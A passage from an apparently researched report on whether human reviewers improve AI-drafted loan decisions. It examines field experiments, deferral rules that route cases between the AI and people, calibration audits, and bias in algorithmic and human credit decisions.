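| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Borrower came by personal referral | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | *+0.15* |
| Officer and borrower share a home province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | *−0.31* |
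| Sales employee works in a remote region | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | *−0.20* |
| Officer was behind the usual pace of approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Busiest hours of the day | 26% | −0.23 | *0.00* | −0.60 |
| Just before or after a public holiday | 5% | −0.39 | *−0.22* | −0.85 |

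The first five rows cover soft information. One officer noted that a client with a pending court case was the plaintiff, and another noted that a client's son was willing to help pay the interest. Such facts were associated with better changes, but Liu points out that the comments mostly record good news. If officers approve doubtful applicants only when they hear something reassuring, the approved loans will make reassuring news look more valuable than it is.

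Agency problems had larger effects. When an officer and a borrower shared a home province, the company made about 1,000 yuan less profit per 100,000 yuan borrowed. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect among loans that had not defaulted, so defaults are not the main explanation. Officers may have given borrowers from their home province a discount. The company also pressured its officers by displaying everyone's approvals on a large screen throughout the day.

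Chen and colleagues treat a request for documents that the AI had already processed as a sign of algorithm aversion, but it might also be a sensible check on a suspicious file. Fatigue is a more convincing explanation for the effects of busy hours and holidays, since an application's merits should not depend much on the time of day.

The largest effect, that of a borrower's other loans, is the hardest to interpret. The December draft treats these loans as a sign of a complex case that overtaxes the officer, while the April draft counts them under behavioural bias. The effect was just as strong among loans that didn't default, and it fell from about 1.5 points to 0.6 when Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount under either limit. Much of it therefore seems to come from loan size. Officers may have been reluctant to lend more to people already in debt, which lowers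 profit on loans that don't default but could still be prudent.

In July 2024 the company began to give equal weight in officers' evaluations to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their approvals over the previous 12 months. The loss from shared home provinces shrank by four fifths, and soft information became more useful. But officers who were behind on approvals did worse than before, and the effects of busy hours appeared only after the change. Holding officers accountable for bad loans seems to have discouraged favours but made the work more tiring.

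This compares two halves of one year, so other changes at the company could have contributed. Chen and colleagues also had to leave out 6,791 loans that had not yet matured, presumably mostly from the later months, so the second half contains more loans that ended early.

All the features in the table, together with the month, the industry and the identity of the officer, explain only about 3% of the variation in officers' contributions, so they would be of little use for predicting whether an officer's change to a particular loan will improve it. A manager could still use the features in the table to improve working conditions, for example by spreading applications more evenly over the day.

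### A randomised trial of discretion

Costello and colleagues randomised who could override the recommendations of a credit model, so they did not need to estimate profit. They worked with Credit2B, a company that scores business customers for suppliers who sell on credit. Its model, a neural network, predicts whether a customer will pay late and recommends a credit limit. The researchers added a slider, set at the recommended limit, which a lender could move up or down to incorporate their "expertise and private information".

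The trial covered 428 lenders and close to 500,000 borrowers. Half of the lenders, chosen at random, got the slider. The others kept the old screen but could still lend more or less than the model's recommendation. Costello and colleagues found that, after the launch, departures from the recommended limits increased by 18% more among lenders with the slider than among the others, which confirms that the slider gave lenders more freedom in practice.

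These lenders moved credit between customers without supplying more overall, and their increases were on average much larger than their cuts. Their portfolios later had better payment records and credit scores than the other group's. The improvement came entirely from private firms with no public accounts or social media presence. Because the lenders given extra freedom were chosen at random, this is the strongest evidence that letting people change a model's decisions can improve lending.

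Where several lenders were competing for a customer, discretion increased both credit risk and later sales. A lender that judged these overrides only by late payments would count them as mistakes. The trial can't show whether the extra sales earned enough to make up for the extra risk.

The results are from 2019 and concern trade credit, which is short-term and carries no explicit interest. The group without public information may also have shrunk since then, and today's systems can read much more of what a small firm leaves online. (Anna Costello also sat on the scoring company's advisory board, which the paper discloses.)

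### Showing reviewers the model's reasons

A bank can change what its reviewers see. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The experiment had four versions, which differed in whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of either people or the algorithm alone, by amounts that varied with the version.

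In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an ASU News interview, Tian Lu explains that the algorithm was already very accurate, so agreeing with it was usually right. The improvement came from a fairly small number of cases. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons did not make them disagree with it much more often, but their disagreements were more likely to correct an error.

Disagreement helped mostly when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to contradict the factors listed for it. For example, a model might recommend refusing a nurse a loan while listing her steady job and low debts as the most important factors. An evaluator could notice the mismatch only if shown the factors as well as the recommendation.

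Wang and colleagues found that too much disagreement made decisions worse. This partly supports Green's warning about reviewers who feel obliged to disagree, although the joint decisions were still better than the algorithm's own. They also found that people and the algorithm disagreed more when they made decisions in different ways, but that this difference did not itself improve the results. So a bank can't assume that an underwriter adds value just because she thinks differently from the model.

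According to ASU News, the collaboration reduced wrong rejections without significantly increasing wrong approvals. That is a better result than simply being more lenient, which would have reduced one error at the expense of the other. (It doesn't show whether men and women, or people of different nationalities, benefited equally.)

The method may work less well for AI-written credit memos. A scoring model's main factors come straight from the calculation, so they can visibly contradict its recommendation. A language model writes its reasons as part of the draft and can fit them to the conclusion. An underwriter looking only for contradictions could have missed the wrong earnings figure in Hahn and colleagues' lending task.

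### LendingClub: did a person review the AI's decision?

Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026), in *Second Opinions*, report a favourable result from consumer lending. They used 2007 to 2020 loan data from LendingClub, an American online platform that let investors fund personal loans. LendingClub verified some borrowers' information but not others'. Woo and colleagues treat verification as human review of the algorithm's decision, and say the platform chose some borrowers for it at random. They compared borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles.

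Verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates, and the extra interest helped predict default even after accounting for the AI's own rate. Higher rates could themselves cause defaults by making loans harder to repay, so Woo and colleagues used a disruption to LendingClub's funding in 2016 to separate this effect from the risk that borrowers already posed. They concluded that the higher rates mainly reflected existing risk. They argue that human screeners interpret the same information differently from the algorithm and add a margin for caution, because undercharging a bad borrower loses them more than overcharging a good one.

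This explanation requires that a person changed the rate. LendingClub's *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source* describes verification as a check of documents such as payslips and tax forms, or an electronic check through another company. If the information is unsatisfactory, LendingClub may refuse the loan or ask for more information, but the description doesn't mention changing the interest rate. A borrower could therefore count as verified even if no person assessed her credit risk or overrode the AI.

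Selection was also mainly targeted rather than random. LendingClub says it chooses applications chiefly because of the applicant's credit profile, seemingly inconsistent information or suspected fraud, and it lists random selection last. It has verified income or its source on 69.6% of the loans issued since 2008. A representative quoted by Business Insider said the company used machine learning to decide which applications needed verification. Renaud Laplanche, then LendingClub's chief executive, explains in Future Nexus' *No Mr Lieber P2P Lending Is Not Gambling* that only the very best borrowers avoided income checks, because they could easily borrow elsewhere.

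If so, verification is partly a sign that LendingClub's models rated the borrower as risky. Matching borrowers on their recorded credit profiles doesn't solve this, because the models use hundreds of data points, some of which may be missing from the profiles. A high risk score might lead both to a higher rate and to a request for payslips. Verified borrowers would then pay higher rates and default more often even if no employee had ever changed a rate. The 2016 disruption doesn't rule this out, because it helps to show whether rates cause defaults, not who set the rates.

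The random checks could be a much better test if researchers could isolate them, but the public data seem to have only broad labels. Bank Innovation's *Nearly a Third of Lending Club Borrowers' Income Is Not Verified* counted 29% of the loans from the first nine months of 2015 as not verified, 43% as "source verified" and 28% as verified. These labels don't distinguish random checks from targeted ones. As it stands, *Second Opinions* is good evidence that verified borrowers were riskier than they looked on paper, but weak evidence that human changes improved the AI's pricing.

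### Bankers with the final say on investment advice

Investment advice is more complicated because the client then decides whether to follow it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied both the review and the client's decision at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The investments were personal loans from an online lending platform. The loans had already ended, so the researchers knew which borrowers had defaulted.

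The researchers first trained a model to predict default from seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan. It correctly predicted the outcome of 73% of the loans set aside for testing. Twenty-seven experienced bankers then advised on ten loans each, once on their own and once after seeing the model's risk rating. The bankers saw the same seven facts as the model and could not contact the borrower. In each round, they could earn €10 if their recommendation on one randomly chosen loan was correct.

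After seeing the ratings, the bankers made recommendations that differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. They were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not reduce quality. But the study included so few bankers that the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of 2.

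Each recommendation was either right or wrong, so a banker who departed from the AI's either avoided a mistake or made one. The averages imply that, out of every 100 recommendations, the bankers avoided 13 or 14 of the AI's mistakes but made 16 or 17 new ones. Unlike the Chinese loan officers, the bankers had nobody to interview, and their judgement did not improve the advice overall.

In the second step, 130 of the bank's customers decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, once alone and once after receiving advice. The researchers told one group that the advice came from the AI, a second that it came from a banker working with the AI, and a third that it came from a banker. The third group got the same advice as the second but wasn't told that AI had played a part.

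On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave the same advice, customers followed it 79% of the time if they believed a banker had worked with the AI, and 68% of the time if they believed it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. It was 21 points for the riskier loans, but smaller and not statistically significant for the safer ones.

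Customers followed the joint advice no more than advice they believed came from a banker alone, so a belief that two advisers are better than one does not seem to explain why they followed it. In a later online experiment with 87 participants, everyone got the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. People still followed it somewhat more if a banker had been involved. Their beliefs about the advisers' accuracy did not explain the difference, which Yang and colleagues attribute mainly to emotional trust.

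Trust helped in this case because the advice was right for seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' final payoffs were 45% higher when a banker was involved. The direction of this result is more credible than its size because they measured payoffs on a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to avoiding payoffs close to zero.

The same trust would cost customers money if the advice were bad. A bank could therefore increase its influence over customers by adding a banker who doesn't improve the advice. This is similar to Green's concern that human review makes flawed systems look acceptable, except that here the banker reassures the bank's customers.

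### When an override is likely to help

The case for an override is strongest when the reviewer has information that the model lacked. The Chinese officers did better when their comments recorded facts from the interview, and the lenders in Costello and colleagues' trial improved on the model only for the firms about which it had the least information. The German bankers had no such additional information.

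A lender can use the same distinction to decide how to handle frequent overrides. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined commercial loans that a scorecard rated for risk before a manager gave the final rating. The managers often changed the scorecard's rating substantially, but fairly simple machine-learning programs could reproduce their final ratings with over 95% accuracy. Financial figures mattered most, and the managers also adjusted for differences between industries, which the scorecard gave too little weight.

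If underwriters keep raising the ratings of farms because the model misreads seasonal income, the bank should correct the model. That would be more consistent than relying on each underwriter to make the same adjustment. It would also leave underwriters more time for cases where they know something that isn't in the data.

But the 95% figure doesn't mean the managers were unnecessary. A program that copies their ratings also copies their mistakes, and the remaining cases may include the ones where private knowledge mattered most. Some of the data also came from judgements about the quality of a borrower's management, and someone has to make those judgements before a program can use them.

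Reviewers with better information can still make worse changes if they have a reason to misuse it. An officer from the borrower's home province may know more about him than her colleagues do, but at the Chinese lender, officers with this tie made worse changes until the company began to hold officers responsible for defaults. Even well-informed reviewers with good incentives did worse when they were rushed. These findings favor reviewing selected cases over reviewing all of them, though a bank would still have to identify the cases where its own reviewers help.

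### How to settle the average effect

None of these studies establishes how much reviewers add on average when they can change any part of an AI-drafted loan. A lender could find out by having both the AI and the loan officer record a complete decision on every application, then choosing at random which one takes effect. The officer would have to decide without knowing which had been chosen, because she might put less effort into decisions that won't count. The difference in average profit between the two groups of applications would be the officers' contribution, and the lender wouldn't need to guess how borrowers would have behaved on other terms.

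The groups have to include every application, with a profit of zero for each refusal, so that the results reflect both the losses officers prevent by refusing bad loans and the profits they give up by refusing good ones. The lender would also need to record how it used the money it didn't lend, because refusing a moderately profitable loan would cost it little if it had plenty of other good borrowers.

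Such a trial could be quite small if officers make a large difference. A rough calculation from the spread of profits in Chen and colleagues' data suggests that about 1,550 loans in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the April draft's average gain of 1,044 yuan per loan. That is only a few weeks' lending for a company that approved 28,000 loans in a year. Detecting the December draft's average loss of 223 yuan would take about 34,000 in each group, or more than two years of lending. (Including refusals would change these numbers somewhat.)

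The main objection is that a random draw would deny loans to some applicants whom an officer would have accepted. The lender could reduce this harm by starting with applications that both the officer and the AI would approve, and randomising only the amount, rate and term. This would test the changes that account for most of the measured effect in Chen and colleagues' data, but not the decision whether to lend.

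For that decision, Liu suggests an easier comparison that needs no random draw. The AI's risk score is continuous, so applicants just above and just below the approval cut-off are nearly alike, but the AI recommends approving one group and refusing the other. Researchers could check whether soft information is still associated with better changes among these borderline cases. This comparison would make the existing data more informative, but the result would apply only near the cut-off, and the applicants whom officers turned away would still be missing.

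## Can the right decisions be sent to people?

A firm that wants people to decide only the cases where they help has to pick those cases before anyone reviews them. Deferral picks them by comparing the AI's estimated chance of error on each case with the reviewer's. The AI system can usually supply its own estimate, but the firm has to estimate the reviewer's from records of how reviewers did on similar cases. Simpler methods leave out the reviewer's chance of error.

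### How the deferral rule works

Suppose an AI system drafts a decision on a loan application and puts the chance that the draft is wrong at *a*. From past cases of the same kind, the lender estimates that a reviewer would get the decision wrong with probability *h*. A wrong decision costs the lender *L* on average, and the reviewer's time costs *t*. If the AI decides, the expected cost is *a* × *L*. If the reviewer decides, it is *h* × *L* + *t*. The case should go to the reviewer when

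*h* × *L* + *t* < *a* × *L*,

which is the same as *a* − *h* > *t*/*L*. If a wrong decision costs $5,000 and a review costs $100, the reviewer has to be more than two percentage points less likely to err than the AI. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give a simpler version that ignores costs and passes a case to the expert whenever she is at least as likely as the AI to be right.

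An older method uses only *a*. The firm picks a confidence threshold, say 90%, and sends a person every case below it. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace this method to 1970 and report the main criticism that it does not account for how well the person will do. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, were among the first to train a system that adapts its deferrals to the expert who receives them.

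A bank might also have people decide every loan above a set size. The four invented loans below show how the methods can select different loans for review. The threshold rule sends a person any loan where the AI's chance of error is above 10%, and the size rule sends any loan above $100,000.

| Loan | Cost of an error | Cost of review | AI's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | Threshold rule | Size rule | Deferral rule |
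|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $2,000 | $100 | 20% | 17% | Person | AI | AI |
| $20,000 | $5,000 | $100 | 4% | 1% | AI | AI | Person |
| $150,000 | $30,000 | $200 | 30% | 35% | Person | Person | AI |
| $400,000 | $80,000 | $400 | 6% | 5% | AI | Person | Person |

A larger loan raises *L*, which makes even a small advantage over the AI worth paying for, so the $400,000 loan goes to a reviewer who is only one point better. But a reviewer who is worse than the AI isn't worth using on a loan of any size. Sending her the $150,000 loan would add $1,500 to the expected cost of errors, on top of the $200 for her time.

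In practice, *L* depends on which error occurs. Alves and colleagues tested deferral on bank account applications, some of which were fraudulent. In their main setting, accepting a fraudster cost about 17.5 times as much as turning away an honest customer. A firm whose errors differ in cost multiplies the chance of each error by that error's cost and adds the two results.

Reviewers' time is also limited, and a firm that applies the rule to each case separately may send every file to its best analyst. Alves and colleagues propose a method that estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each application, then searches for the allocation with the lowest expected cost of errors that keeps everyone within their workload. On average, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% compared with other methods. However, the nine analysts were simulated, and the applications were synthetic records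 based on real ones.

Some deferral methods train the AI to do well only on the cases it will decide itself. Alves and colleagues advise against this, because the AI would have to decide cases it was not trained to handle whenever too few analysts were available.

A firm has to estimate the chance of error case by case. According to *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), earlier work showed that a rule based only on the overall accuracy of the person and the AI generally can't outperform both the person alone and the AI alone.

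### A worked example with 10,000 cases

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applications. The AI is wrong on 3% of the 8,000 it is most confident about and on 20% of the other 2,000. If it decides all of them, it makes 240 + 400 = 640 errors.

The lender could have underwriters decide the 2,000 doubtful cases instead. If they are wrong on 15% of these, they make 300 errors and the total falls to 540. If they are wrong on 25%, they make 500 errors and the total rises to 740. Even when the AI correctly flags the cases it is more likely to get wrong, sending them to underwriters reduces errors only if the underwriters make fewer errors on those cases than the AI would.

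Even these reviews may not be worth the money. If each costs $50, the lender pays $100,000 for 2,000 reviews to avoid 100 errors, which makes sense only if an error costs more than $1,000 on average.

Sending only some of the doubtful cases can also help when the underwriters are no better than the AI on average. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of the 2,000 doubtful cases, so the lender gains nothing by sending them all. In half of these cases, the underwriters can ring someone who knows the business, and they are wrong only 10% of the time. In the other half, they are wrong 30% of the time. If the lender sends only the first half, the total is 240 + 100 + 200 = 540 errors, the same as with the better underwriters but with half as many cases to review.

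So far the underwriters have made their own decisions. If they review AI drafts instead, deferral helps by concentrating the errors. Take the reviewers from the earlier example, who catch 44% of wrong drafts and wrongly change 1% of right ones. If they review all 10,000 drafts, the number of errors falls from 640 to 452. If they review only the doubtful 2,000, it falls to 480. The lender gets 85% of the benefit from a fifth of the reviews. (The real figure could be lower, because errors in doubtful cases may be harder to spot. It could also be higher, because people tend to find more errors when errors are common.)

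### Do people do better on the hard cases?

In car lending, experienced staff did worst on the hard cases, which it seems natural to give them while the machine handles the easy ones.

Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams report the experiment in *Rise of the Machines*. One of the ten largest American car lenders, which buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships, introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and ran it alongside its human underwriters. It randomly assigned each of about 2 million applications to the machine or a person, with equal probability. Around 140,000 of the applications became loans.

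The machine's loans had a profit margin 2.7 percentage points higher (10.2% in relative terms) and a default rate 1.6 points lower (6.8% in relative terms). The machine and the underwriters performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but as loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got much worse while the machine's stayed fairly stable. The machine's profit advantage was about 4.2 points for borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to income, compared with 1.8 points for everyone else.

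These results are per loan, so they don't show which side earned more in total from the applications it received. But the comparison suits deferral, where the lender chooses between a person and the machine.

Incentives explain part of the gap. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate if a high-risk borrower wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters were bidding against other lenders, and they could offer risky borrowers a competitive rate on loans just below that limit. Among those loans, the ones the machine underwrote had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years than the ones people underwrote. A lender could reduce this agency problem by changing how it rewards underwriters. If it doesn't, deferral could make the problem worse, because a model's predictions may well be uncertain for risky borrowers near a limit, and those cases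 would then go to the people with the strongest reason to approve them.

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams measured a loan's complexity by how large an error they would expect when predicting default. A loan is complex in this sense if its recorded facts, or hard information, are difficult to combine into a forecast. Machines are good at combining such facts. The underwriters bought loans through dealers, so they probably knew little about a borrower beyond the file.

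An early version of the paper, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), gives the usual argument for the opposite result, that people can consider more nuanced information about borrowers with low incomes or short credit histories. That can still be true where a reviewer is able to obtain such information, as the loan officers in Chen and colleagues' study did by interviewing applicants. An AI's doubt about a case doesn't by itself show whether a person could resolve it:

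| Why the AI is unsure | Example | Would a reviewer help? |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded facts conflict | A borrower with nine debts, an old bankruptcy and a recent pay rise | Probably not, judging by the car loans |
| An important fact is missing from the file | A restaurant with falling sales whose owner has just signed a lease on a better site | Yes, if she has time to ask |
| The outcome depends on something nobody can foresee | A sound borrower in a town with one large employer | No |

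A lender could therefore ask reviewers to record whether they learned something new about each case, then use those records to predict which future cases need a phone call. The AI's confidence would be only one input to that prediction.

### Evidence from medicine: a person or the AI, but rarely both

A firm can also show the reviewer the AI's estimate before she decides. This should work best, since she would have the AI's evidence as well as her own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who examined chest X-rays of past patients. In some cases they also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

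The AI, which had the X-rays but not the clinical history, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a problem was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Clinical history improved the diagnoses slightly.

The radiologists seem to have made two mistakes. They gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both came largely from the same X-ray. An underwriter could make the second mistake if a borrower's low cash balance worries her and she becomes more worried when the AI rates the borrower as risky because of that same balance.

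Agarwal and colleagues then used a version of the deferral rule to assign each case to the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with AI help, counting a radiologist's time as a $10 cost. For one type of lung abnormality, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is so costly that the radiologist's time hardly matters, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's estimate. The researchers conclude that cases should usually go to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to both. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI help.

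This conclusion is a problem for any firm that shows its reviewers an AI draft, but it may not apply to written drafts. The AI was an image classifier that gave probabilities, and Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether the result applies to generative AI. The AI's estimates also slowed the radiologists by about 4%, while an AI-drafted credit memo can save an underwriter hours of writing. A bank that withheld the memo would lose much of the benefit of using AI.

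### Designing the split

Two of the radiology researchers, Nikhil Agarwal and Alex Moehring, later worked with Alexander Wolitzky on the fact-checking experiment described earlier, whose participants were members of the public. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, so that following it was no better than guessing, people were right about 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, they did worse than if they had copied its answer.

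From these results, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that people should decide only the statements for which the AI's estimate was between 33% and 69%. They then tested five designs. The table shows each design's accuracy and the time people spent per statement, both averaged over all statements, including those the AI decided alone.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy | People's time |
|---|---|---|---|
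| People | Nothing from the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People | The AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | The AI's estimate, simplified to three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Nothing from the AI | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Splitting the work was therefore more accurate than either full automation or universal review, and it took less than half as much of people's time as universal review. The AI's estimate helped people who had to decide everything, but added almost nothing once the AI had decided the statements it was sure about. People could learn little from an estimate near 50% on the statements that remained.

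The participants also underused the AI's estimates, mostly because they overrated their own information, whereas the radiologists underrated the AI. A split copied from a published experiment depends on that experiment's participants, so a bank has to measure its own underwriters.

A bank also has to repeat the measurement when it changes models. When Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the split for GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of statements sent to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%. A bank that kept its old threshold after such an upgrade could go on paying people to make decisions that the AI now makes better.

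### Errors the AI is sure about

In the worked example, 240 of the AI's errors are in cases that never reach an underwriter, so even perfect underwriters couldn't bring the total number of errors below that.

The lender can at least check that the AI's confidence is calibrated, meaning that decisions it gives a 3% chance of error are wrong about 3% of the time. A firm can correct poor calibration using past cases whose right answers it knows. If only 88% of the drafts the system marked "95% sure" were right, the firm treats a 95% score as 88% from then on. Agarwal and colleagues did this with GPT-4o in the fact-checking experiment. They sorted its raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true.

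The raw scores came from the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to the words "true" and "false". Newer reasoning models don't readily provide such probabilities, so the researchers had to ask GPT-5.6 Sol for a number, and it often gave a rounded one. The problem is worse for longer texts. Ahuja found that models' stated confidence in summaries of company filings was almost useless.

Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true, so a lender should estimate *h* from its reviewers' results rather than from how sure they say they are.

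Good calibration is not enough to make deferral work. A system that gave every case in the worked example a 6.4% chance of error would be perfectly calibrated, since 640 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, but the lender would have no basis for choosing which cases to send to people. A system can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for a small group. Suppose the 8,000 confident cases include 200 recent immigrants with credit histories from abroad, and the AI is wrong about 30% of them. They account for 60 of the 240 errors. The AI is wrong about only 2.3% of the other 7,800 cases, so the overall error rate is still 3% and the calibration check does not reveal the problem.

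The remedy is for people to audit a random sample of the decisions that the AI made alone. If the lender audits 400 of the 8,000 cases, it should find about 12 errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within roughly 1.7 percentage points. About ten of the 400 cases would involve recent immigrants, and about three of those would be errors. Three errors are too few to establish a pattern, but they would be a quarter of all the errors found, in a group that makes up only 2.5% of the sample. The lender could then examine another 100 files from that group and, if they confirm the pattern, send such applicants to underwriters.

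The sample has to be random because the lender doesn't know in advance which high-confidence decisions are wrong. If it audits only cases where somebody complained, it will miss every applicant who was wrongly refused and didn't complain.

Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose an auditor decides the 400 cases without seeing the AI's answer and is wrong 10% of the time. She will disagree with the AI in about 50 cases but be right in only about 11 of them. If the lender counted every disagreement as an AI error, it would put the AI's error rate at 12% instead of 3%. It therefore needs further specialists to examine the disagreements, as the radiology researchers relied on a panel of five. For refused loans, even a panel can only judge whether the refusal was reasonable. To learn whether these applicants would have repaid, the lender would have to approve a few of them at random.

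Random assignment also helps estimate *h*. A lender can easily record what the AI would have decided in every case, but it learns what a person would have decided only when it asks one. Mou and colleagues point out that a deferral system collects data on an expert's accuracy only from the cases it sends her. If the lender stops sending underwriters a certain kind of case because they once did badly on it, it will never find out whether they have improved. The car lender avoided this problem because it used a coin toss for every application. A lender could get similar information at lower cost by assigning a small percentage of its applications at random.

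### When conditions change

A model that is well calibrated in January can be overconfident by June if fraudsters change their methods, or if interest rates rise and borrowers who could afford their repayments no longer can. The model may still estimate a 3% chance of error for the same cases when the true figure has reached 6%, and the deferral rule will continue to leave those cases to the model.

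Audits can reveal this sooner than loan defaults, which may take months or years to occur. If the lender audits 400 confident decisions every month and the error rate doubles, the expected number of errors would rise from 12 to 24, far more than chance would normally produce. The lender could then send more cases to people until it has recalibrated the model. It would need spare capacity to do so, because a downturn that makes the model less reliable may also bring more applications for underwriters to examine.

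Reviewers' reliability also changes, sometimes within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% by late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks an expert's recent results and sends her fewer cases when she starts making mistakes. It was more accurate than ordinary deferral in three tasks outside finance, though the experts were simulated.

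The system needs to learn fairly soon whether the expert was right. A bank can find this out soon enough for ledger entries but not for five-year loans. For loans, limiting how many files an underwriter handles in a day is a cruder but more practical protection against fatigue.

### When reviewers see only the doubtful cases

Deferral changes the mix of cases that reviewers see, and this can change how they decide. An underwriter who used to see a cross-section of applicants now sees mostly doubtful ones. She may become suspicious of everyone, or she may start to rate mediocre applications as good by comparison. Either way, an estimate of *h* from before the change may no longer be accurate. Agarwal and colleagues criticise earlier work on deferral for assuming that people's beliefs and effort stay the same whatever cases they receive.

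A lender can tell its underwriters how often applicants of the kind they now see default, and measure the underwriters' errors again once they are used to the new work. It can also put the audit sample in their normal queue, so that they see some ordinary applications without knowing which ones. This works best if underwriters decide without seeing the AI's draft, since otherwise they may follow it in the audit cases too. Adding ordinary cases would make AI errors rarer in the queue, which tends to make people less attentive, but the effect should be small. If the lender added 400 audit cases to the 2,000 doubtful ones, the AI's error rate across the queue would fall only from 20% to about 17%.

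## Does review protect applicants from unfair decisions?

An underwriter can show that a figure in a draft is wrong by pointing to the document that contradicts it, but often no document in the file reveals unfair treatment. Suppose a model estimates women's average chance of default at 6% when the true figure is 5%, and the lender charges them slightly more as a result. Each woman's file contains a plausible risk estimate and a matching rate. The lender can detect the mistake only by comparing predicted and actual defaults, and would need about 4,200 loans to women to have an 80% chance of finding it. An underwriter who reads 40 files a week would take two years to see that many, even if every file were a loan to a woman.

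### Bias that no single file reveals

Real differences between groups can be small. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined 79,251 personal loans from an American online platform that approves and prices loans without human involvement. They reasoned that if a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn about the same return. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, so the pricing seems to have favoured Black borrowers.

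The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same data. Their model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk, although it used neither gender nor race. A reviewer who expected bias against both groups and lowered the rates for both would have corrected the error for women but worsened the error for Black borrowers.

Reviewers may also have their own biases, and not always the expected ones. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, found that evaluators at a microlending platform favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because they believed women were better risks. In an earlier version of the study, *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022), the approval gap was smaller among repeat applicants, which suggests that evaluators learned from repayment records. Ayalew and colleagues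 (2023) found no gender bias in 3,696 evaluations by financial providers in a business plan competition, where the researchers randomly assigned the owners' gender. A bank therefore can't assume that its reviewers are biased, or in which direction.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory AI. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which a simulated investment tripled. The borrower could then return between 0 and 300 points. The same people also completed a timed addition task, which served as the job in the hiring half of the experiment.

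The researchers used these results to train AI systems that predicted who would do well. The discriminatory version used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality. (That is a narrow definition of fairness, since Coots and colleagues' model also left out gender and still overestimated women's risk.)

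In the summer of 2023, 705 banking professionals and 706 human resources professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. According to the conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), 460 of them worked alone, 474 had a fair AI and 477 had a discriminatory one. Those with an AI saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic it considered. The researchers told them whether their AI considered gender and nationality. Bankers earned more if an applicant they had chosen repaid more.

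The fair AI and the discriminatory AI had the same weak influence on professionals. Even when an AI's grades for two applicants differed most, professionals chose the one it graded higher only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They also didn't rate the fair AI as any fairer than the discriminatory one.

Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared among those with the fair AI. The discriminatory AI moved choices towards men, but Gaudeul and colleagues are inconsistent about how far. Their main analysis describes a smaller bias against men, while their summary and the conference paper describe a new bias against women. The change was clearest among male professionals, who went from favouring women to favouring men.

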